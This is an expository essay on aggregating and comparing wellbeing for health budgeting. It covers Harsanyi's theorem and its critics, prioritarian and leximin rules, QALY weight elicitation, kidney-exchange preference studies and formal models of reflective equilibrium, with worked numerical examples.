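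McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas describe four ways to justify comparing wellbeing between people. The first is to claim that fully informed and rational people would agree about which lives are better, even if their actual preferences differ. The second is to treat the comparisons as objective facts. The third is to treat them as the judgement of a single impartial planner, and the fourth as a social consensus that need not be unanimous. Harsanyi took the first approach. He argued that everyone, if rational, would have the same preferences between living in Ann's situation with Ann's tastes and living in Bob's with Bob's. John Broome and others have heavily criticised this argument. A ministry is more likely to rely on a planner's judgement or a consensus, and then the comparison is itself a moral input.

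Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a shared unit outside anyone's mind. Let φₜ(x) be the social state x after a change of size t, such as giving everybody t more units of some good. The change serves as a unit for a utility function u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every feasible t. If the same kind of change does this for everyone's utility function, their utilities are comparable. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who relies on such a unit, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, must rank states by the sum of utilities.

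Several units may qualify, however, and they can lead to different social rankings. For preferences that fit the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Caradonna and Raines show that three well-known rules differ only in the unit they use. Harsanyi's rule adds the utilities as given. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utility to run from 0 (their worst outcome) to 1 (their best) before adding. The Nash rule multiplies people's gains over a baseline, which is the same as adding the logarithms of the gains. If 0 and 100 mark Ann's and Bob's worst and best outcomes, relative utilitarianism favors helping Bob, because his rescaled gain would be 0.5 and Ann's 0.4. It would do so even if Bob's scale covered only minor ailments and Ann's ran from agony to perfect health. The choice of unit can therefore decide who gets help, and Caradonna and Raines accept that this choice may require moral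 considerations.

### Whether these utilities measure wellbeing

Suppose Ann finds 36 healthy years for certain exactly as good as a fair coin toss between 16 years and 64. Her utility function could be √h, where h is her healthy years, because √36 = 6 is the average of √16 = 4 and √64 = 8. The toss averages 40 years, four more than the certain option she finds equally good. Each further year may add less to her wellbeing, or each year may add the same amount and she dislikes risk. Her choices between lotteries fit both explanations.

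Sen, and later John Weymark, used this gap to argue that Harsanyi had not justified utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians add up wellbeing, which they define separately, whereas Harsanyi adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and none of his axioms connects the two. If Ann's utility is √h only because she dislikes risk, the theorem counts √h even though her wellbeing is h. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005) argues that expected utility theory is ordinal while utilitarianism needs cardinal numbers. For example, if every lottery has a positive expected utility, squaring those utilities gives new scores that put the lotteries in the same order.

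Broome and Mathias Risse reply with an argument from measurement theory. Weymark grants that their argument identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but doubts that it gives a good moral reason to use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities in particular. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, questions the objection's starting point. She argues that people never used "wellbeing" for one precise quantity, so there was no fixed scale that Harsanyi's utilities could fail to match, and that he defended utilitarianism as fully as anyone could coherently ask. Caradonna and Raines reply mathematically that if utilities must share a unit and people's preferences are varied enough, von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and their normalised logarithms are essentially the only building blocks available.

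These replies make Harsanyi's scale look less arbitrary. They are less helpful on the practical question of whether the ministry should value Ann's later years less because she is cautious about gambles. Most people can understand that question without a theory of measurement, and would want a reason for the answer.

### Fair chances and equal outcomes

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's theorem leaves no room for fairness. Suppose one dose of a drug is left, and Ann and Bob are equally badly off and would gain equally from it. Call the outcome x if Ann gets the dose and y if Bob does. Society is indifferent between the two outcomes, written x ~ y. By independence, ½x + ½x ~ ½x + ½y. The left side is giving the dose to Ann, and the right side is tossing a fair coin for it, so the coin toss is no better. Many people think it is better, because it gives Bob a chance.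 Diamond concluded that society's ranking should not have to satisfy independence.

One reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. If "Ann gets the dose and Bob never had a chance" is a different outcome from "Ann wins the toss", independence no longer makes the two options equal. But Harsanyi's sum includes only people's utilities, so the unfairness has to lower Bob's utility to count. That is plausible if he resents being passed over, but less so if he never learns there was a dose.

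A companion case concerns equal outcomes instead of equal chances. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, take it from the economist Roger Myerson. Under the first plan, a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both get a wellbeing of 1 or both get 0. Under the second, it decides which of them gets 1 and which gets 0. Each person has a half chance of 1 under either plan, so Pareto indifference implies that the plans are equally good. Someone who cares about equality may still prefer the first, because Ann and Bob always end up equally well off.

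Gustafsson and colleagues derive a sum without assuming that people or society maximise expected utility. Their main condition on society is that if one plan turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good. When the size of the population can vary, the only condition they need on individuals is a weak one, which does not apply to Myerson's case. Even so, their axioms together imply a sum, and Myerson's two plans get the same total, so an egalitarian has to reject at least one of the axioms. They add up transformed wellbeing, so a unit of wellbeing can count for more when it goes to someone with less.

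### The choice of social welfare function

A social welfare function assigns a single number to a list of everyone's wellbeing. *Measure of Morality* (Wei, 2026) illustrates the need for such a function with three societies of two people, (5, 9), (6, 6) and (6, 7). Someone could plausibly judge that (6, 6) is better than (5, 9) because it is equal, that (6, 7) is better than (6, 6) because one person gains and nobody loses, and that (5, 9) is better than (6, 7) because neither is equal and (5, 9) has the larger total. These judgements form a cycle, which no assignment of numbers can match, so anyone who adopts a social welfare function has to give up at least one of them.

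The main possibilities are:

- The sum adds up wellbeing. It ranks (5, 9) first with 14, then (6, 7) with 13 and (6, 6) with 12.
- Priority to the worse off, or prioritarianism, first converts each person's wellbeing with a curve that rises but gradually flattens, then adds the results.
- Rank weighting multiplies each person's wellbeing by a weight that depends on their position, with the largest weight for the worst off.
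- Worst-off first, or leximin, prefers the society whose worst-off person is better off. If those tie it compares the next worst off, and so on. It ranks (6, 7) first, then (6, 6), then (5, 9).

These rules need different comparisons between people. The sum requires only that a one-unit gain means the same for everyone, while leximin requires only that we can tell who is worse off. Priority requires both, and the curve also needs a fixed zero.

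Rank weighting can also make the choice between two societies depend on people who are equally well off in both. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), an earlier version of their paper, gives an example. Four people's wellbeing levels are weighted by 7, 5, 3 and 1, from worst off to best off, and the total is divided by 16. The society (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 1 and beats (5, 0, 1, 1), which scores 13/16. If the last two people drop from 1 to 0 in both societies, the first becomes (1, 1, 0, 0) and scores 4/16, while the second becomes (5, 0, 0, 0) and scores 5/16, so the order reverses. Egalitarians can defend this because only the first comparison involves perfect equality. But a ministry may not want its choice between two treatments to depend on the health of people who would get neither.

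### Scoring the programmes with a square root

A simple prioritarian method scores each person by the square root of their lifetime healthy years. A programme's benefit is how much it raises the score of each person it helps, multiplied by the number of people helped. Everyone else's score stays the same, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

| Programme | Square root without it | Square root with it | Gain per person | People helped | Total gain |
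|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | √50 = 7.07107 | √55 = 7.41620 | 0.34513 | 10 | 3.45 |
| B | √20 = 4.47214 | √40 = 6.32456 | 1.85242 | 2 | 3.70 |
| C | √80 = 8.94427 | √80.1 = 8.94986 | 0.00559 | 600 | 3.35 |

The ranking is now B, A, C, the reverse of the ranking by total years. The curve is twice as steep at 20 years as at 80, so a small gain for someone who would have 20 healthy years counts twice as much as the same gain for someone who would have 80.

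If a healthy year adds the same wellbeing to any life, the curve represents the moral judgement that a benefit matters more when the person receiving it is worse off. This differs from valuing equality, because each person's score depends only on their own years, not on anyone else's. Someone who thinks later years add less wellbeing could use the same curve, but for them the calculation would be an ordinary utilitarian sum. B scores 3.70 either way, so people who disagree about the reason for the curve can still agree on the budget.

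The readings lead to different rankings under risk. Suppose Bob, unlike Ann, cares only about his average number of years, so he is indifferent between 40 years for certain and a coin toss between 16 and 64. A ministry that averages square roots scores the certain option √40, or 6.32, and the toss (4 + 8)/2, or 6. It therefore prefers the certain option although Bob is indifferent, which violates Pareto indifference. A prioritarian could instead apply the curve to each person's average years, which makes the options equal again and also favours a coin toss in Diamond's case. But then society's ranking violates independence. Harsanyi's theorem implies that anyone who wants to keep the curve as a moral judgement separate from Bob's own preferences must give up either Pareto indifference or independence.

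Leximin also ranks the programmes B, A, C, because B helps the two people with the fewest healthy years and A helps the next ten. If C helped 663 people instead of 600, the square-root rule would rank it first, but leximin would never do so, however many people C helped.

The square root is also sensitive to two choices that are easy to overlook:

- The zero. Adding 100 to everyone's lifetime years makes no difference to a ranking by the sum. Under the square root, C then scores 2.24, A 2.02 and B 1.76, which restores the ranking by totals. Healthy years have a natural zero, but many wellbeing scales do not.
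- The power. A square root raises years to the power 0.5. With a power of 0.6, C comes first again with 6.24, ahead of B with 6.22 and A with 6.15.

### Aggregation without completeness or continuity

Harsanyi's axioms require a ministry to settle on one such curve, even if it cannot decide between several. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) show that much of his approach survives without that requirement. They start with a single ranking of prospects, the gambles over levels of wellbeing that a person can face. The same ranking applies to everybody, so it contains the comparisons between people. It has to be transitive but may leave some prospects unranked, treat some goods as infinitely better than others, or violate independence. They then prove that exactly one social ranking satisfies three further axioms:

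- Anteriority: if each person faces the same prospect under two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good.
- Reduction to prospects: if everyone is certain to end up equally well off, society ranks the lotteries as the individual ranking does.
- Two-stage anonymity: if a lottery leads to one of two further lotteries, swapping people's places in one of them makes no difference.

The proof takes any lottery and mixes, with equal probability, every version of it in which people have swapped places. Two-stage anonymity makes the mixture exactly as good as the original. Everyone in the mixture faces the same prospect, an equal chance of being in each person's position. Anteriority then makes the mixture as good as a lottery that gives everyone that prospect and guarantees that they all end up equally well off. Reduction to prospects ranks any two lotteries of this kind. The result is Harsanyi's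 impartial observer without his assumptions about how the observer ranks gambles.

Programme A, for instance, becomes a gamble with a 10 in 612 chance of 55 healthy years, a 2 in 612 chance of 20 and a 600 in 612 chance of 80. If the individual ranking compares gambles by average years, the social ranking adds up people's years, but if it compares them by the average square root of years, the social ranking gives priority to the worse off. In their 2017 version, McCarthy and colleagues derive leximin from an individual ranking that first minimises the chance of the worst outcome, and rank weighting from one that violates independence by giving extra weight to bad results.

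The theorem permits so many rules that it is a weak argument for any of them. *utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, presents the paper as an answer to critics such as John Rawls, who complained that utilitarians assume precise comparisons of wellbeing on which society does not agree. A commenter pointed out that Rawls's own concern for the worst off also fits the axioms, so the theorem generalises both views without favouring either. McCarthy and colleagues call the whole family "quasi utilitarian" and would reserve "utilitarian" for the members that satisfy independence, which still have the form of a sum. No rule in the family gives weight to fair chances or equal outcomes, so Diamond's and Myerson's cases count against all of them.

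Their 2019 paper keeps independence but drops the common scale. In its example, a person values two units of fame above one of love and two units of love above one of fame, but cannot compare one unit of each. Money matters to this person only as a tie-breaker. Representing such preferences takes a list of numbers rather than a single number. With suitable Pareto conditions, society's ranking is still given by a sum, which adds up these lists across people. Under one of these conditions, society must not rank x at least as high as y if somebody cannot compare the two, even if everyone else finds x at least as good.

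Kurata and Nakamura study people who each have several utility functions and rank one option at least as high as another only when all of their functions agree. Suppose some members of a health board prefer A to B and the rest can't decide. The usual Pareto condition doesn't apply, because not all members rank A at least as high as B. But none of them ranks B at least as high as A, and Kurata and Nakamura require that society not do so either. They prove that if there is at least one pair of outcomes that everybody firmly ranks the same way, then for every way of choosing one utility function per person, some weighted sum of the chosen functions must be among those that society uses. Society therefore can't settle a hard decision by ignoring the functions that conflict.

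A ministry unsure whether to add years or their square roots can apply the same method and accept only the rankings on which both agree. The two rules rank A, B and C in exactly opposite orders, so they agree on no pair. If the ministry can narrow the choice to adding years raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.6, B ranks above A for every power in that range, and only the position of C remains open.

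## Setting the weights from people's stated values

The ministry could let the public set the power of its curve and every other disputed weight. It would then rely on stated values, which are what people say they value when asked directly or through structured choices.

It needs such answers even before it chooses a curve. The three programmes add healthy years, but most treatments improve years that are only partly healthy, so somebody has to decide how much a year with chronic back pain is worth as a fraction of a healthy year. Health economists use these fractions as weights to count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in a state with a weight of 0.7 counts as 0.7 QALYs. On the conventional scale, which YHEC's *Utility Elicitation* sets out, perfect health scores 1 and death scores 0.

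### Gambles and shorter lives

The standard gamble is the lottery-ticket method with perfect health and death as the two prizes. Someone imagines living with back pain for life and is offered a treatment that could either cure them or kill them immediately. If they would accept a 90% chance of a cure and a 10% chance of death, but no worse odds, the weight of back pain is 0.9.

The time trade-off removes the risk. The person compares ten years of back pain with a shorter life in perfect health, and an interviewer shortens the healthy life until the person finds the two equally good. If the healthy life is then seven years long, the weight is 7/10, or 0.7. For a state that seems worse than death, one version adds ten healthy years before the ten years in that state. Someone who finds those 20 years only as good as four healthy ones gives the state a weight w such that 10 + 10w = 4, so w is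 −0.6.

The same person could easily give both answers about back pain. Curing ten years of it would then gain one QALY by the standard gamble and three by the time trade-off. The standard gamble relies on expected utility theory, so it goes wrong if people exaggerate small chances of death or mind losses more than they value gains. The time trade-off relies on every year of life being worth the same. People who care little about distant years give them up readily, which lowers the weight, while people who hate to give up any years raise it. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022) mention a suspicion that the weights come out too high overall in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*. Both methods usually involve a series of follow-up questions, which Ternent and Tsuchiya (2012) examine as another source of bias in *A note on the expected biases in conventional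 iterative health state valuation*. Dolan, Gudex and colleagues conclude in *Valuing health states* that neither method can be a perfect proxy for utility.

In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) tried to close the gap between the two methods by correcting people's answers for loss aversion, distorted probabilities and the unequal value of extra years. The two methods gave significantly different weights before the correction but not after it, though the study covered only three states of imperfect health. Looking across studies in *Do we agree on health state outcomes?*, Balázs and Brodszky (2026) found small average differences between the time trade-off and other measures, but large variation between studies that they could not explain.

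Economists have a similar dispute about money. People often choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. Many researchers conclude from this that people have no stable preferences and construct them on the spot. But *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) suggests that, because all such measurements are noisy and different techniques may be noisy in different ways, two techniques can disagree about a preference that really exists.

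Britain's newest health weights come from the time trade-off. They apply to the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that rates mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression on five levels each, which makes 3,125 possible states. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports 1,200 interviews about 102 of these states. Each person valued ten, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from the health economics society ISPOR. A statistical model estimated the weights of the remaining states. The worst state has a weight of −0.567, close to the −0.594 in the 1990s weights, but anxiety, depression and trouble with usual activities now count for more.

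### Choices between patients

In a choice experiment, nobody has to name a probability or a number of years. Participants pick between two options that differ in several features, and researchers fit a model to the picks. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score. If options i and j have scores pᵢ and pⱼ, the chance that a participant picks i is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) use three patients to illustrate how scores are fitted to people's preferences. Of 100 people, 63 prefer patient a to patient b, 72 prefer a to c, and 58 prefer b to c. If a's score is set at 1, b's is about 0.57 and c's is about 0.40. These scores predict that 64, 71 and 59 people would have those preferences. The predictions are close, but they aren't exact because two adjustable scores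 have to fit three results.

Their experiment concerned kidney exchanges, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm finds the swaps, and someone has to decide which patients get priority. Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 online participants to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Participants named age as relevant 80 times and as irrelevant 10 times, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Health-related behaviour (53 against 5) and general health (44 against 9) came next, well ahead of having dependents (18 against 5).

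The researchers then reduced the top three attributes to two values each. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This gave eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people judged every pair, making 8,092 choices. They chose the young light drinker without cancer in 94.0% of the pairs that included that patient, and the old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4%. With the score of the young light drinker without cancer set to 1, the same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, a young heavy drinker without cancer scored 0.103, and the lowest-ranked patient scored 0.003.

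The scores predict that about 81% of people would pick the first patient over the second, which doesn't mean that the first matters four times as much. The model measures how reliably people agree, and that may have little to do with how much is at stake. For example, if 99 people in 100 would give a kidney to someone who gains ten years and a month over someone who gains ten years, the model gives a ratio of 99 to 1 for a difference of one month.

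Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties between sets of swaps that each helped the maximum number of patients. They ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of matching. About 61.7% of patient–donor pairs found a match with or without the scores, but when the scores were used, the highest-scoring kind of patient got a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. Almost all of the change was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) made very little difference.

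A related model scores features instead of whole patients. Suppose each extra year of life adds 0.1 to the logarithm of the odds that people pick a patient, and each dependent adds 0.5. One dependent is then worth five years, whether the patient stands to gain six years or sixty. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney patients. Ten of them instead used thresholds or other rules in which a feature's importance changes with its level. A model with fixed weights can still predict many of these people's choices but be wrong about what they value.

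### Comparing the criteria themselves

A ministry can also ask officials directly how important each criterion is. In the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used method for doing this, an official compares two criteria at a time. Suppose the official judges saving life 3 times as important as total benefit, total benefit 2 times as important as the number of people helped, and saving life 4 times as important as the number helped. Each cell below shows how many times as important the row's criterion is as the column's.

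| | Saving life | Total benefit | Number helped | Row geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving life | 1 | 3 | 4 | ∛12 = 2.289 | 0.62 |
| Total benefit | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | ∛(2/3) = 0.874 | 0.24 |
| Number helped | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | ∛(1/8) = 0.500 | 0.14 |

The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of the product of its three entries. Dividing each row's mean by the sum of the means, 3.663, gives that row's weight.

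The official's answers are slightly inconsistent. If saving life is 3 times as important as total benefit, and total benefit is twice as important as the number helped, then saving life should be 6 times as important as the number helped, but the official said 4. The weights are a compromise, with ratios of about 2.6, 1.7 and 4.6 instead of the official's 3, 2 and 4.

The consistency ratio measures the size of the mismatch. Multiplying each entry in the top row by the weight of its column, adding the results, and dividing by the weight of saving life gives 3.018. The other two rows give the same figure. Perfectly consistent answers would give 3, the number of criteria. Dividing the excess of 0.018 by 2, one less than the number of criteria, gives 0.009. Tables of three criteria filled in at random average about 0.58 on this measure, so the ratio is 0.009/0.58, or about 0.02. By a common rule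 of thumb, a ratio below 0.10 is acceptable. If the official had said 6, the ratio would be zero and the weights would be 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11.

A low ratio is evidence only that the answers are consistent with each other. An official who said 3, 2 and 6 without thinking would get a perfect ratio. The questions are also vague, because "three times as important" isn't tied to a number of lives or an amount of benefit. Suppose that only programme B saves lives, and that each programme is scored by its share of the total on each criterion. B then scores 0.69, C 0.23 and A 0.08. Now suppose four more programmes identical to B apply for the money. Each of the five accounts for only a fifth of the lives saved and scores 0.16, while C scores 0.18 and moves into first place, although neither B nor C has changed. Scoring every programme against the best one on each criterion would prevent this reversal,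 but the official's answers give no reason to prefer either way of scoring.

### Asking the same people again

All these methods rely on people giving much the same answers from one week to the next. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2023), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave people the same moral dilemmas twice, a week apart, changing only the characters' names. Between 8% and 20% of participants reversed their judgment about whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others.

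Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated six comparisons, with the patients and their features in a different order. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, answers to the three easy comparisons were at least 99% stable. On the three controversial ones, people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. In one of these, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six comparisons.

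Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the instability. In the controversial cases, people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, and when a pop-up asked them to confirm, they changed the answer less than 2% of the time. Answers were least stable when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, against 73% for models of two different people. The 80% figure overstates the instability, since models of an artificial respondent who followed fixed rules without error agreed on only 89%.

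Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. They changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time on average, most often when many features favored different options. Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a ministry would want to discard their later answers, or they may have been working out what they really thought, in which case it would want to keep them. The ministry couldn't determine which from a record of choices alone.

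Some instability in people's answers may not be a fault. Someone who thinks two patients have equally strong claims can choose differently each time without changing their mind. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish this indifference from conflict, such as having to choose between saving one's mother and saving 1,000 strangers. Forcing people to choose hides both indifference and conflict. In their simulations, allowing the answer "undecided" considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn people's values.

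Flanigan and Si also describe priorities that concern the whole pattern of decisions. Suppose someone wants young and old patients to get equal shares of the year's kidneys. They can't choose between one young and one old patient without knowing who got the other kidneys. If they alternate between choosing the young patient and the old one, the standard model treats their principle as noise. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases cannot reveal the strongest priorities of this kind, even to a researcher who is looking for them. The researcher would have to ask about the rule itself, because asking more people the same questions would not help.

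One way to set the weights is to find out which moral theory each person holds. In *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, Seakgwa (2024) built three tools to do this for machines that let users choose which theory the machine follows. One tool used psychological questionnaires, another scenarios about values, and the third thought experiments. In a test with 20 participants, all three were acceptably easy to use and equally inaccurate, though such a small test could have missed a real difference between them. Even the questionnaires, which psychologists had already validated, failed to predict participants' moral judgements.

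### Whose answers count, and how to pool them

Patients and the general public can give different weights to the same condition. People who live with a disability often adapt to it and rate their health higher than outsiders would. Using their ratings would not always help them, because it lowers the calculated benefit of a cure. If the weight of a condition rises from 0.5 to 0.7, an extra year of life with it adds 0.7 QALYs instead of 0.5, but curing it for a year adds only 0.3 instead of 0.5.

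The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the British health service, requires weights that reflect the general population, and it doubts that answers from the 1990s still do. The ABPI, the drug industry's trade body, reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set of weights.

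NICE reported that, in a sample of 39 past decisions, the change made cancer medicines and most other medicines that lengthen life better value. For treatments that did not affect how long people lived, the cost per QALY rose by an average of 59%, so the same treatment at the same price is now counted as producing about 37% fewer QALYs. NICE acknowledges that people with some chronic and disabling conditions may lose out, but considers the new weights more accurate. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that the new weights could also favour cancer treatments at the end of life, which NICE's own rules on severity had given relatively less priority.

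Once the ministry has chosen whom to ask, it must combine their differing answers. Suppose Ann thinks saving life is three times as important as total benefit, and Bob thinks it is one third as important. The ordinary average of 3 and 1/3 is 1.67, which puts saving life ahead. But if the ministry asks how important total benefit is compared with saving life, the average is again 1.67, which puts total benefit ahead. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because √(3 × 1/3) is 1 in either direction, but it gives the two criteria equal weight, which neither Ann nor Bob thinks is right.

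Pooling people's choices can also hide disagreement. When Boerstler and colleagues compared a patient who would gain ten years with one who would gain 20, people chose the first 52.9% of the time. Individuals switched their choices about 14% of the time, so the majority might be different in another week. Yet in Freedman and colleagues' simulations only the order of the scores had much effect, so a bare majority can redirect almost as many kidneys as a near-unanimous one. If 51% of people favour the young whenever there is a tie, the old lose every tie, even though 49% of people would have chosen them.

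A larger majority would make the order more secure, but it wouldn't make it right. Freedman and colleagues kept race out of their patient descriptions because most participants who raised it considered it an unacceptable ground for priority. Their rule admitted an attribute if more people named it as relevant than as irrelevant, so in a more prejudiced population it could have admitted race. Anyone who would still exclude race in that case needs a principle that doesn't depend on people's answers. Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They wanted patients, donors and surgeons to be involved, and experts to advise whoever makes the judgements.

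There is still a good case for asking the public. The ministry spends public money, moral philosophers disagree about the weights, and officials who set the weights privately also impose somebody's values. A survey can also expose a preference that the ministry should question. Participants ranked the young heavy drinker without cancer below the light drinker whose cancer was in remission. If they thought a drinker's new kidney would soon fail, a doctor could tell them whether that is true, and the ranking might change. If they blamed the drinker for being ill, the ministry has to decide whether blame is a good reason to refuse someone a kidney.

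## Checking the framework against moral intuitions

More survey answers won't settle whether blame is a good reason to refuse someone a kidney. Moral philosophers usually approach such questions through reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls set out in 1971. People adjust their principles and their judgements about cases to each other until the two agree. As a procedure, it looks like this:

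1. Collect judgements about cases, and note how confident you are in each.
2. Propose a principle that would explain them.
3. Work out what the principle implies for other cases.
4. Where an implication conflicts with a judgement, revise whichever you are less sure of.
5. Repeat until nothing needs to change.

Suppose an official is 70% sure that a heavy drinker should wait behind other patients for a kidney. The official is also 75% sure of a principle that would explain this: people who caused their own illness have a weaker claim to treatment. But the principle implies that a firefighter who breathes in smoke during a rescue should wait behind someone who fell ill by chance. The official is 95% sure that this is wrong, so the principle has to change. A narrower version, covering only avoidable risks that people take for pleasure, implies that a skier with a broken leg should wait behind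 other patients, which the official is 90% sure is wrong. The official can add an exception for sport, or give up the principle and lose the reason for ranking the drinker lower.

Rawls would start only from considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. He would also discard judgements that people make hesitantly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives a reason to keep hesitant judgements: someone with far-right views may feel only a faint pull towards equality, and discarding that judgement at the start would remove something that might have changed their mind. A quantitative framework can keep such judgements by recording them with low confidence.

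Narrow reflective equilibrium only matches principles to the judgements people began with. The wide version, which Rawls preferred, also brings in rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant scientific evidence, such as how far heavy drinkers can control their drinking. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every plausible principle, so in practice people compare a few.

### A formal model of the procedure

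Critics complain that "equilibrium" is too vague a notion to rule anything out. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answer with a version that runs on a computer. It has a fixed pool of sentences about a topic and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept, and a theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures:

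- Account, how well the theory matches the commitments, is 1 − (d/N)², where N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting their negations. The mismatch d rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each sentence that it implies and the person has no view on.
- Systematicity is 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves. A single principle always scores 1.
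- Faithfulness is 1 − (f/N)², where f is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or reversed.

The total is a weighted sum of account, systematicity and faithfulness. In their worked examples, Beisbart and colleagues use weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1, respectively. The person first keeps their commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest total, then keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest total. They repeat these two steps until neither changes anything.

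The examples use seven abstract sentences, and the health budget can supply a meaning for each. Two of them are principles. The total principle is to fund whichever programme adds more healthy years, and the worst-off principle is to fund whichever one helps the patients who would otherwise have fewer. The other five are judgements:

| Judgement | Total principle | Worst-off principle |
|---|---|---|
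| C should come before A | Implies it | Implies the opposite |
| B should come before A | Implies the opposite | Implies it |
| 30 more years for someone who would have 20 should come before 2 more for someone who would have 70 | Implies it | Implies it |
| Among equally badly off patients, the larger total should come first | Implies it | Silent |
| Between equal totals, the worse-off patients should come first | Silent | Implies it |

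An official starts by accepting all five judgements and neither principle. The judgements are consistent, but neither principle implies them all. The model then takes these steps:

| Step | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Theory | Adopt the worst-off principle, and make the fourth judgement a second principle | 0.9705 |
| 2. Commitments | Put A before C, accept the worst-off principle and reject the total principle | 0.9867 |
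| 3. Theory | Drop the second principle | 0.9908 |
| 4. Commitments | Drop the fourth judgement | 0.9918 |

The official ends up ranking the programmes B, A, C. But at the first step, the total principle combined with the fifth judgement would have scored the same. The model breaks such ties at random, and the other choice leads to the ranking C, A, B. The same starting judgements and weights can therefore produce opposite rankings.

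The last step is also hard to defend. The official gives up a sensible judgement, that among equally badly off patients more benefit is better, only because the worst-off principle doesn't imply it. Dropping it raises account by 0.0071 and lowers faithfulness by 0.0061. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.12 and systematicity 0.53, the official would keep the judgement. Beisbart and colleagues accept that the method needs such weights and that its supporters haven't yet said how to set them.

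They prove that the score never falls from one step to the next and that the process always ends. It doesn't always reach the best available score. Of 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95% did, and in 75% of those the theory implied all the final commitments and nothing else. When the researchers varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four versions of the model more widely and found that such complete agreement was rather rare. Performance depended so heavily on the weights and the sentences that they drew no general conclusion about any version.

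Their pools contained at most 18 sentences, but one philosopher's reconstruction of a single article on the trolley problem needs 25. Since a person can accept, reject or leave open each sentence, Freivogel and Cacean calculate that every revision involves 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, candidate sets of commitments. The original model also leaves out confidence, so it treats the official's 95% judgement about the firefighter the same as the 70% one about the drinker. Beisbart and colleagues did this to keep the model simple, and think confidence would be easy to add.

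### Fitting old cases and predicting new ones

The rule about blame fits every case the official has considered, once it includes an exception for rescuers and another for sport. In statistics, a curve with enough parameters can pass through every data point, including the erroneous ones, and then miss the next point badly. In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers argues that moral philosophers run the same risk whenever they revise a theory after each counterexample.

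Powers's example is Immanuel Kant, who held that we must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means, but also that husbands are superior to wives. Someone could reconcile the two by adding a special clause to the principle, to fit what people around Kant took for granted about marriage. The clause would give wrong answers elsewhere, such as that unequal pay is acceptable. Powers doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way.

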